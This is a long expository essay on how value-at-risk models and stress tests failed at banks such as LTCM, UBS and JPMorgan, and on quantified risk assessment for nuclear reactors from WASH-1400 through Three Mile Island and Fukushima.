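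Forced selling is harder to model because it depends on what other firms do. In Bookstaber's account, a crisis begins when prices fall in a market where many investors have borrowed heavily. Lenders demand more cash, the investors sell to raise it, and prices fall further. When nobody will buy what they are selling, they sell something else. The Hunt family, for example, had borrowed to buy silver. After the silver price collapsed in 1980, they sold cattle to pay their lenders, and the silver and cattle markets began to move together. A bank couldn't have predicted that from past prices, and even with perfect records of its own holdings, it wouldn't have known what the Hunts owned.

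VaR may sometimes have made this selling worse. When prices become more volatile, VaR rises, and a bank that ties its lending or trading to VaR has to cut back just when others need a buyer. Bookstaber thinks this probably aggravated the Asian crisis of 1997. O'Brien and Szerszen are more doubtful that it aggravated the crisis that began in 2007. The five banks' VaRs did rise together, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82, but over months, which seems too slow to set off a sudden rush to sell. The evidence that investors sell together in a crisis is much better than the evidence that VaR makes them do it.

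### The record at large banks

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared VaR with daily results at six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. If the figures had been right, the banks would have had about 36 breaches between them. They had only 16, and 14 of those came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Outside those three months, the banks breached VaR less than once in every 1,000 days.

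Some of this caution came from the banks' accounting. They counted fees from customers in their daily results but not in VaR, which made breaches rarer. Some also added up separate VaRs for different trading desks, as though every desk would have its worst day at once. Regulators penalized banks for too many breaches but not for too few.

O'Brien and Szerszen later found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared results from the early 2000s to May 2007 with results from the crisis that followed. The last column of the table shows how far the worst breach exceeded that day's VaR, as a multiple of the bank's average VaR during the crisis.

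| Bank | Days in breach before the crisis | Days in breach during the crisis | Worst breach, in multiples of average VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 26 |
| 5 | no comparable figure | 2.7% | 2.7 |

Over the whole period, four of the five banks had a breach rate statistically consistent with 1%, but almost all the breaches came during the crisis, and at two banks the worst ones were enormous. Someone who checked only the overall rate would have missed this and thought the four banks' models worked. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) also found that the internal models of seven banks tended to overstate VaR between 2001 and 2014. A risk measure can therefore look cautious on average and still be far too low when a bank most needs it.

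The banks could have done somewhat better with the information they had. In both studies, the researchers calculated an alternative VaR using only each bank's past daily results and a standard model called GARCH, which raises its forecast soon after large gains or losses. For most of the banks that had breaches in the fall of 1998, the GARCH VaR rose 80% to 250% from the previous three months, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. In the later crisis, the GARCH VaR still had too many breaches, but it had fewer than the banks' own VaR, and they weren't clustered. So part of the failure came from slow updating, which banks could have fixed without giving up VaR.

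Faster updating has its own problems. O'Brien and Szerszen found that GARCH overreacted to single days with very large losses. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) report in *Model risk of risk models* that different risk models usually agree in calm periods but disagree much more when markets are in distress. A bank would have trouble knowing in advance which model to choose for the next crisis.

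### Three large losses

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund founded in 1994 by former Salomon Brothers traders and two economists who later won the Nobel Prize. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) reports that it earned investors 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996. It then returned about a third of its capital and borrowed more to keep making the same trades. Before its collapse, it had nearly $5 billion in capital and more than $100 billion in assets. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, LTCM lost more than $3.5 billion in about six weeks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by private institutions.

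According to Rahl in *Value-at-Risk*, LTCM had told investors that its daily results had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of $45 million. If the daily results had been independent of each other and had followed a bell curve, the standard deviation over 30 trading days would have been about $250 million (45 × √30). The fund lost 14 times that, which is practically impossible under those assumptions.

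Forced selling best fits the case of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Bookstaber says that the fund had little money in Russia, but investors with money there were forced to sell what they could, including Danish mortgage bonds, in which LTCM had invested heavily. Data from calm markets also made the danger look smaller. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames the fund's underestimate of risk on its reliance on short-term history and its concentrated positions. Borrowing turned a bad loss into a threat to other institutions, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) identifies excessive borrowing as the main policy issue.

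Value-at-risk models missed the mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 mainly because they left out some positions and risks. Banks had pooled risky "subprime" home loans and sold claims on them in layers. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and the top layer is a claim on $80 million of it. The lower layers absorb the first $20 million of losses, so the top layer loses nothing unless the pool loses more than 20% of its value. If the pool loses 30%, the top layer loses $10 million. Rating agencies gave many top layers their highest grade, AAA, and the layers' prices barely moved while house prices were rising.

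Some banks left these securities out of VaR entirely. The Swiss bank UBS included its holdings but, as Jorion explains, treated the AAA layers like ordinary AAA corporate bonds. These layers could go from no losses to very large ones once losses had used up the lower layers. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007, and its losses exceeded its VaR on 29 days that year instead of the expected two or three.

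A better choice of past data might not have helped much. Stulz points out that there was no record of house prices falling while investors held large amounts of subprime securities. Anyone could imagine such a fall, but estimating its likelihood and its effect on these securities took judgment. Stulz adds that people inside a bank can easily dispute a subjective forecast. If real estate experts said a sharp fall was unlikely, managers would have little reason to pay for a study of its effects.

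In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rivals nicknamed the bank's London trader the "London Whale" for the size of his positions. His unit had exceeded its VaR limit in January, and the bank then adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported VaR. In April JPMorgan reported a first-quarter average VaR of $67 million for the unit. In May it returned to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

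JPMorgan's own 2013 review found that a spreadsheet in the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake made prices look about half as volatile as they were. Even with correct arithmetic, the model would have left out an important risk. The unit's positions were so large that it couldn't get out of them without moving prices against itself. The case is therefore another example of an omitted risk, like the mortgage losses.

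A bank can lower its VaR without lowering its risk, and it may not even need an error to do so. Danielsson (2008) reports in *Blame the models* that the most commonly used models give very inconsistent VaR forecasts, even in what may be the easiest case. A unit over its VaR limit can therefore look for a respectable model that gives a lower figure.

### The argument over whether VaR failed

Nassim Taleb calls VaR "a fraud" and told an audience at Columbia that such measures make people "cross the street blindfolded". He also criticizes yes-or-no forecasts for ignoring the size of a disaster. David Einhorn, who founded the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, compared VaR to an air bag that always works "except when you have a car accident". He thought VaR could be catastrophic if it gave senior managers and regulators a false sense of security.

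The timing of the breaches fits Einhorn's comparison of VaR to an air bag well. Defenders reply that VaR was never meant to work like one. Jorion says it's a misconception to treat VaR as the worst possible loss, because a bank's losses will exceed a correct VaR on one day in 100. He thinks banks should also look at losses beyond the cutoff and run stress tests, and he points out that a good stress test requires the same detailed records of a bank's holdings as VaR does.

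A risk manager who had lunch with Taleb compared VaR to an aircraft's altimeter, which has errors that pilots know how to handle. Taleb answered that pilots can compensate because they know roughly how large those errors are, but nobody knows how large the errors are in markets. O'Brien and Szerszen's table supports Taleb's point. At three banks the worst breach was at most about three times the average VaR, but at the other two it was 26 and 38 times. The VaR figures did not indicate this difference in advance.

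Jorion also criticizes how banks used VaR methods. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13.611 billion of capital to cover all its risks over a year with 99.98% confidence. At that level, losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in 5,000 years, but analysts had data on only a few business cycles. Jorion thinks the true figure could have differed by several billion euros. The insurer AIG used a similar calculation to claim that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed, and later needed a $170 billion government bailout.

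Stulz objects to judging risk management by its results. He imagines an investment fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. Its expected return is 24.05%, so its managers might sensibly accept the risk. If the fund then lost 70%, they would not have misjudged anything. But if the true chance of that loss had been 25%, the expected return would have been only 1.25%, and taking the risk would have been a serious mistake. The fund loses 70% either way, so Stulz concludes that nobody can tell from the loss whether its true chance was 1% or 25%.

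He is right that one loss can't prove the managers made a mistake, but it is some evidence that they did. A 70% loss is 25 times as likely if its true chance was 25% as it is if the chance was 1%. Suppose the fund had first had four good years, as LTCM did. Those years are less likely if the chance of such a loss was 25%, but the whole record, including the loss, is still about eight times as likely at 25% as at 1%. Someone with very strong reasons to trust the managers could reasonably go on believing them, but everyone else should become more suspicious.

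A record of breaches is much stronger evidence than a single loss. Jorion, who agrees with Stulz in general, says the 29 breaches at UBS show decisively that its system was flawed. LTCM's figures also look worse than those of Stulz's imagined fund, which gave the disaster a 1% chance, while LTCM's daily figure implied almost no chance. Stulz defends managers who knew the odds and were unlucky, which doesn't seem to describe the managers at either firm.

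It is still unclear how much VaR is to blame. Ten straight days of small losses prompted Goldman Sachs managers to meet in December 2006. They studied VaR and other models, and the bank then cut its mortgage holdings. Bookstaber, who had spent years in charge of risk at large firms, told Congress that VaR was not central to the crisis. Regulators didn't let banks use VaR to set capital for many of the most complex mortgage securities, and relied instead on credit ratings, which turned out to be badly wrong. Some banks had also let their stock of unsold securities grow from a few billion dollars to $30 billion or $40 billion, which managers could have seen without a model from a list of what the bank owned.

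## Whether value-at-risk displaced scenario work in banks

By 2007 most large banks ran stress tests as well as calculating value-at-risk (VaR), so VaR had not eliminated scenario work. But it could still have displaced some of that work if banks wrote milder scenarios, or paid less attention to severe ones, because they trusted the VaR figure. Inquiries after the crisis found mild scenarios and inattentive managers at several firms, but they also found reasons for both other than trust in VaR. The clearest case of quantification taking up staff time comes from a regulator.

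### Eleven firms compared

In the fall of 2007, seven supervisory agencies from five countries sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, and then met their senior managers. The agencies published their findings in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

Firms with larger unexpected losses tended to depend on one or a few methods and accept the results without much challenge. Firms that avoided such losses usually compared several measures. Some also looked at the face value of everything they held, which is crude but requires no assumptions about how prices move together. Face values would still have shown managers how large their positions were in the pairs of bonds and default insurance that most banks' systems treated as almost riskless.

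The more successful firms were therefore using at least as many numbers as the others. One of them used VaR to find problems, investigating whenever profits or losses seemed out of line with it. Another firm in the survey recommended a VaR with a 5% cutoff instead of the usual 1%. Losses should exceed that figure on 12 or 13 trading days a year, instead of two or three, which gives managers more occasions to ask what they have missed. Advocates of quantification expect it to prompt this kind of investigation.

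Most of the firms ran stress tests, with mixed results. Several that lost money had based their tests on the same historical data as their VaR, so the tests "provided no new information." Some, like UBS, had also treated the top layers of mortgage pools as ordinary AAA corporate bonds in both the tests and VaR. These firms did scenario work, but it couldn't reveal anything that VaR had missed.

At some firms, risk managers couldn't persuade their superiors to take severe scenarios seriously. The larger the imagined shock, the less plausible their superiors found it. Years of reassuring VaR figures may have encouraged this attitude, but years of rising profits would have too, and the Senior Supervisors Group didn't try to separate the two effects.

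### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion from the start of 2007 to mid-2008, far more than most of its competitors. Roughly half came from the safest-looking layers of mortgage pools, which UBS had created and kept.

UBS first investigated itself, in a report prepared by its own lawyers and internal auditors with help from outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. They had an obvious interest in a sympathetic account, but the national regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, made its own inquiries. Its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms the bank's conclusions in all relevant respects.

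UBS treated the top layers as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to VaR, so it left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers also saw only net positions, which excluded whatever the bank considered hedged. For some holdings, UBS had bought protection that covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the holding's value, yet it left the whole holding out of the position data given to senior managers. On a $1 billion holding with 4% protection, the protection would pay for the first $40 million of losses and UBS would pay for the rest, up to $960 million. UBS held $50 billion of the top layers by the time the crisis began, and it didn't understand how much it had at risk until August 2007.

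A limit on the total size of the balance sheet would have needed no model. Senior managers discussed one as early as 2005, but a risk committee rejected it in March 2007, and the bank introduced hard limits only in the middle of the year. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission counts over-confidence in the existing risk controls among the bank's significant failures. This is probably the best evidence from any of the inquiries that trust in measurement weakened another safeguard. It isn't conclusive, because executives also hoped to shrink the balance sheet by other means, and the Commission accepted that going without a limit was a legitimate business judgment.

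At UBS, though, stress testing was the executive board's main tool for managing risk. The scenarios were too mild, and the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* explains that both VaR and the stress tests relied on five years of fairly good growth. Advising UBS to use scenarios instead of VaR would have meant recommending what its top executives already did.

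Staff did raise concerns. UBS's own analysts published research on the worsening subprime market, including a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", while trading desks were asking for higher risk limits. But even these analysts didn't expect AAA securities to suffer losses. The bank's internal auditors did warn a risk committee how suddenly losses could reach the top layers. The committee asked for a thorough study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

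The auditors made this point while discussing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business that UBS closed in May 2007. Setting up and then reabsorbing the business took so much of senior managers' time that, in the regulator's view, other issues didn't get enough attention. That distraction had nothing to do with quantification. UBS also blamed its pay system, which gave employees too little incentive to protect the bank's long-term interests, Lanka Business Online reported.

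Ratings clearly affected where UBS put its money. Varma points out in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that the bank began buying American asset-backed securities for its cash reserve in 2002, after its credit officers lowered their rating of Japan. UBS assumed that it could sell these securities within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't, and it wrote down $1.99 billion on the reserve. Jorion describes a similar process across the bank. Mortgage securities looked riskless but paid noticeably more than the rate at which banks lend to each other, so every unit accumulated them. When a measure misses a danger, people may not only neglect the danger but also take on more of it, because the extra return seems to carry no risk.

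### A regulator with its attention elsewhere

In *The Turner Review* (2009), Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, criticizes VaR and argues that complex mathematics gave banks "false assurance" that they could ignore simpler warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending. Risk as measured by VaR was low in the spring of 2007, just before the crisis. Turner thinks the problem went beyond poor data, because past prices may be no guide at all to some future events. In that case, banks were facing Knightian uncertainty, meaning that they could not assign probabilities to those events.

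Turner doesn't show that any particular board ignored rapid growth because its VaR was low. The closest example is UBS. Turner also reports that the price of insurance against banks defaulting was near a historic low before the crash. The investors who set that price weren't running the banks' models, although some may have relied on the banks' published figures. Their complacency suggests that many people would have missed the danger even if banks had never calculated VaR.

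Turner's account of his own agency, the FSA, is more useful on the question of crowding out. Before the crisis, the FSA's work on bank safety was "heavily skewed" toward Basel II, international rules that let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against loans. Agreeing and applying these rules took very large numbers of skilled people at the FSA and at every bank. As a result, Turner writes, the FSA paid too little attention to growing risks on trading desks and to the danger that banks would run out of cash. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran short of cash in 2007.

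This fits the definition of crowding out better than anything the inquiries found at a bank, because a large project to quantify one set of risks used up the staff and attention that other risks needed. However, Turner gives no staff numbers, and he was judging with hindsight. A thousand pages of new rules about something unquantified might have kept the FSA just as busy. He also blames the agency's belief that markets correct themselves and its lack of analysis of the financial system as a whole. An agency with those views might have neglected the same dangers even with more staff.

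### Banks that trusted models and banks that didn't

Inquiries work backward from a disaster, but Anette Mikes, who studies risk management, was studying banks' risk officers before the crisis. For *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time*, she examined 15 international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, when she couldn't have known which ones would lose money. More than half of the chief risk officers were frequently involved in strategic decisions, but they disagreed about how much models could do. In another version of the study, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she describes one group that considered models robust and highly relevant to decisions, and a second that thought they were useful for a narrower set of risks and relied on experienced staff's judgment for many of the others.

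Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, asks whether the spread of risk measurement is as inevitable and dangerous as its critics suggest. She drew on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others, conducted over about ten years. She distinguishes two attitudes, "quantitative enthusiasm" and "quantitative skepticism". The enthusiasts' departments devoted themselves to measurement, while the skeptics' departments gave top management alternative future scenarios and expert opinions on emerging risks. All these banks were in an industry that used risk models, so Mikes concludes that whether a bank measures risk relentlessly depends on its culture.

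Her findings count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, because some banks measured risk and still did serious scenario work. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which banks run by enthusiasts would have written more scenarios if their models had been less impressive. But the risk officers at those banks might never have cared for scenarios, whatever tools they had. Interviews can't settle which explanation is true, because nobody assigned the two kinds of officer to banks at random.

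Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009) that the problem was broader than models. He says risk management had become a way of producing evidence that a bank had followed a proper process, such as setting an "appetite" for risk and documenting its controls. That process had little room for the ways in which one bank's troubles could spread to others. Power's paper is an essay, and he didn't measure how risk managers spent their time. But the Swiss regulator noticed something similar at UBS, where risk controllers faced daily pressure from traders who found their checks tedious, and tended to complete those checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. If Power is right, replacing VaR with compulsory scenarios could simply produce more paperwork.

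Banks also have reason to keep an inaccurate model when everyone else uses it. *The Usefulness of Inaccurate Models* (2009), by the sociologists of finance Yuval Millo and Donald MacKenzie, describes how the American options market adopted the Black-Scholes-Merton formula, which estimates what an option is worth. Exchanges, regulators and the market's clearing house built the formula into their procedures, and people went on using it after the stock market crash of October 1987 exposed serious errors in its assumptions. Millo and MacKenzie credit its success mainly to its usefulness for communication and organization. For example, a trader and a regulator could discuss the same figure even if neither thought it was quite right.

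That is one market's history, and VaR may have spread for different reasons. But it suggests that people can come to rely on a number without being misled by it. If a bank uses VaR to compare its trading desks, set their limits and report to its regulator, a manager worried about a risk that VaR leaves out has to make a separate case for considering it each time. Colleagues may agree that VaR is incomplete and still have no routine way to act on the worry.

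### Whether anyone believed the figures

Bankers may have known that their figures were too low and reported them anyway. Dan Borge, a former bank risk executive, writes in *A return to credibility* that some of the people overseeing risk were ignored by their superiors, some were cheerleaders for the business, and others were "blissfully unaware" of what was going on. Only the last group fits the explanation that bankers were falsely confident.

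The rules gave banks a reason to understate VaR. Before the crisis, a bank's capital requirement for trading was roughly its VaR multiplied by a factor between 3 and 4, which rose with the number of days in the past year on which losses had exceeded VaR. Suppose a bank's VaR should be $100 million. If it reported that figure and had few breaches, it would need $300 million in capital. If it reported $70 million instead, it would need only $210 million at first. Even if it then had so many breaches that the factor rose to 4, it would need $280 million, still less than if it had reported accurately. The higher factor alone therefore didn't remove the incentive to understate VaR, though the regulator could also order the bank to fix its model.

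Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng tested whether banks responded to this incentive in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They found that when a bank's own capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. The pattern was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was strained. A bad market could cause both the fall in capital and the losses above VaR, so the researchers also compared banks facing different incentives under the penalty rules, and the results again supported deliberate underreporting.

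Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found the same problem in lending. Their study, *The Limits of Model-based Regulation* (2016), uses German loan records from the introduction of Basel II. Banks moved their loans to the new model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare them with loans still under fixed rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the model-based rules defaulted more often than the others, even though banks had to hold less capital against them.

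Banks also charged higher interest on these loans. The researchers infer that the banks knew about the risk their models understated and priced it in, while reporting a lower figure to the regulator. This is good evidence against false confidence, at least among the people who set interest rates, and the harm came instead from holding too little capital.

Banks' risk models can differ for legitimate reasons. Dialogue's *The risk fallacy* reports that they give very different capital requirements for identical portfolios, but a bank that manages its risks more actively may have some reason to hold less capital. Deliberate deception also doesn't explain what happened at UBS very well. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. UBS's investment bank kept adding to its mortgage holdings in the second quarter of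 2007 and considered asking for higher limits, which would have been strange if its managers had expected a collapse.

Managers could also go wrong by rejecting a model. Samuelson (2011), in *Why risk analysis fails*, repeats an account by William Kahn, who ran the risk modeling group at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. Kahn said the chief executive trusted market prices over the model's estimates until the company had underpriced its mortgage risk by $50 billion. Kahn was defending his own group's work, which is a reason for some caution, but if his account is accurate, Fannie Mae would have done better to rely more on its model.

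Both explanations have support. Some bankers understated risks they knew about, while others did not notice risks that their measures left out. Better disclosure of what a model omits might have helped at UBS, but it would have done little about the German loans.

### What regulators changed

After the crisis, regulators kept quantified risk measures but tried to make them less likely to understate risk. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, first added "stressed VaR", which requires a bank to apply the price changes from a year of severe losses to its current positions and hold extra capital based on the result. This stops a few calm years from making the figure too low, but it doesn't help with positions the bank has left out of the calculation.

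The committee's later trading rules, finished in 2019, replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, as the main basis for capital. They also cover risks that banks lack the data to model. To include a price or rate in its model, a bank must usually find at least 100 real transactions or firm quotes for it in a year, or at least 24 if every 90-day period has at least four. If the data fall short, the bank must calculate its loss from that risk under a stress scenario and hold capital against that loss.

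This charge is one of the few rules that make a company pay for what it can't model. A bank can avoid the cost by finding better data or selling the position, and both are useful. But someone has to list a risk before anyone can find that the data for it are inadequate, so the charge only covers failures that are known but hard to quantify and misses those nobody has imagined.

Regulators also took over some of the scenario writing. In 2009 the US authorities tested how 19 of the largest American banks would cope with a deeper recession, and Congress later required such tests regularly. A bank's managers could no longer dismiss the exercise because the scenario seemed implausible to them. The FSA went further by requiring "reverse" stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. That makes it harder to stop at mild scenarios, though the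 staff still have to think of the causes.

Countries have been slow to adopt the newer trading rules. Canada and Japan have applied them since 2024. The European Union postponed them until January 2027, and Britain planned to start then too, with its rules for banks' own models following a year later. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 and began revising it after banks objected. Risk.net reports that most banks are choosing to use a standard formula set by regulators instead of their own models under the new rules. The special charge applies only to banks that use their own models, so it will affect relatively few.

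Some evidence suggests that stress tests have become routine too. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), compared the losses that the Fed projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 and found them almost perfectly correlated. Some similarity is reasonable, since banks don't change completely in a year, but a test with such predictable results is unlikely to reveal many new dangers. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and asking for comments on its scenarios before each test, which would make it easier for outsiders to find mistakes and for banks to prepare.

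Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The main scenarios in the Fed's annual stress tests for the two previous years had combined a recession with very low interest rates, and the bank wasn't yet subject to those tests anyway. But the bank had measured the risk itself. According to the Fed's review of the failure, the bank's model showed it exceeding its limit for interest-rate risk, and in 2022 managers changed the model's assumptions so that the excess disappeared.

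### What a comparison of banks can show

The supervisors who compared eleven firms already knew which ones had lost money. They could easily have described a bank that did well as open to challenge and one that did badly as mechanical, even if the two banks' meetings were much the same. With so few firms and so many practices to look at, some patterns will also appear by chance. Suppose that five of the eleven firms lost heavily, and that five firms followed some practice for reasons unrelated to risk. Of the 462 possible groups of five firms, 31 include at least four of the heavy losers, so the practice would look harmful about 7% of the time. If the supervisors had considered 50 such practices, about three would be expected to look harmful even if none of them mattered.

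The comparison is also limited because it stops at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis, and the supervisors warned that their findings might not be final. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, turned to firms that had depended too heavily on uninterrupted funding. A firm could have avoided mortgage losses in 2007 and still have been in danger a year later.

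Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli avoided some of these problems in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme share price falls during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

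This is stronger evidence than the supervisors' comparison, because the scores came from records that the outcome couldn't change. But a cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the board's caution. The score measures how much influence risk managers had, and gives little evidence of whether they used it to promote models or scenarios. The evidence therefore supports giving risk managers more authority, but doesn't show what they should spend their time on.

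Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Turner found no clear link between how intensively a country supervised its banks and how well they came through the crisis. By early 2009, Spain and Canada had both done relatively well with very different styles of supervision. Turner suggested that Canada may have benefited from a simple cap on how much banks could borrow relative to their capital, but Canada's mortgage rules were also unusual. Spanish banks needed a rescue in 2012, so his list of successes would have been different a few years later.

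Banks adopted VaR at different times, so a researcher could compare scenario work at early and late adopters, much as Behn and his colleagues compared German loans. But the inquiries and field studies didn't record how many people worked on scenarios or how often their findings changed a decision.

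## Risk estimates for nuclear reactors and spacecraft

Nuclear engineers were calculating the odds of a disaster almost 20 years before banks adopted value-at-risk. Their record includes the best evidence that quantified risk assessment can direct attention to neglected failures. A 1975 study of American reactors singled out the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the regulator had done little about it by then, and later Japanese assessments left out the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011.

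### The study that put a number on meltdowns

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators asked reactor designers to name the worst accidents they considered credible, such as a sudden break in a large cooling pipe, and to build plants to withstand them. This kind of scenario analysis didn't show how likely a disaster was. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1957 government report that calculated alarming consequences for a worst-case accident. Some of the experts consulted for the report refused to estimate the probability of such an accident because they thought nobody could know it.

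The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began an update in 1964. A contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The Commission recognized that these figures were impossibly optimistic and decided not to publish the update. When a senator asked to see it in 1970, the Commission refused but promised a new study.

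The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, directed about 60 people for three years. Using fault trees and event trees, they estimated that a reactor's core, which holds the fuel, would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They also estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody, and that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. The researchers admitted that they couldn't prove they had covered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

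Critics in Congress thought the study sounded too certain, and the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether the main estimate was too high or too low. It might be too low because the analysts had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, or too high because they gave operators no credit for improvising, as operators had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

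The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agrees that the error range was too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also thought that nobody could build a complete fault tree, and that analysts should instead show that whatever they omit is small. The panel wasn't convinced that the study was right to treat fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible.

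But WASH-1400 had also found dangers that regulators were neglecting. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while the study found that small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk. It also traced the largest single contribution to meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. Engineers could have listed small leaks without estimating how often they would happen, but they needed such estimates to learn that small leaks mattered more than large breaks, which are more violent but rarer.

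Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the findings on small leaks and human error. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. A senior official recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short account by the NRC's historian. The overconfident summary had discredited the whole study, including the parts that were right.

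### Three Mile Island

Two months later, pumps failed at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed on the control panel. Operators misread the water level and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public.

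The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind WASH-1400 had warned about. The study had also predicted that the containment building would hold in most such accidents. But it hadn't described this sequence of events. Bartel points out that its analysts had studied a reactor from a different manufacturer and didn't foresee operators turning off the pumps because they misread an instrument.

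A near miss had given better warning of the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the leak in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that one of the manufacturer's engineers had warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same sequence of events could happen again with worse results. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

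So the industry had a quantified study that identified the right type of accident and an incident report that described almost the exact sequence, but it acted on neither in time. This counts against the idea that quantification had distracted people from small leaks. It also suggests that finding a neglected danger does little good unless someone has the authority to act on it.

After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and researchers began new studies of human error, fires and earthquakes. These were among the subjects Lewis and colleagues had said WASH-1400 handled badly. In this case, quantification probably led researchers to search more for failures, although its reputation had recovered only because of the meltdown.

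### What the Fukushima assessments left out

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded most of them. Three reactors melted down over the following days. Thirty-six years earlier, WASH-1400 had identified a total loss of power as an important route to a meltdown. But the plant's core-damage estimates covered only failures that began inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis.

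The plant's owner, TEPCO, had considered tsunamis separately and assumed a maximum height of about 6 meters. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a type of earthquake government seismologists considered possible could send a wave of up to 15.7 meters onto the site. Managers asked a professional society to study the matter further and hadn't raised the defenses by 2011. Reuters reported after the accident that TEPCO engineers had also published a probabilistic study, which gave roughly a 10% chance that a tsunami would test or exceed the plant's defenses within 50 years.

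The tsunami was therefore an unmodeled failure mode that people knew about but had left out of the main assessment. This is good evidence of omission, but weak evidence that quantification drew attention away from the danger, because TEPCO's managers had a scenario and a probability that indicated the danger and postponed acting on them. If the managers took reassurance from any figure, it was probably the 6-meter design height, which specified the size of wave the plant should survive, not the probability of a larger one.

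Risk assessments also usually treated each reactor on its own. At Fukushima, the tsunami hit all the reactors at once, and trouble at one spread to others. An explosion at the first reactor damaged cables that workers had just laid to bring power to the second. A hydrogen explosion at a third reactor later damaged the hoses meant to cool the second. An analyst who assessed each reactor separately would have assumed that staff could give that reactor their full attention and that no neighboring reactor would explode.

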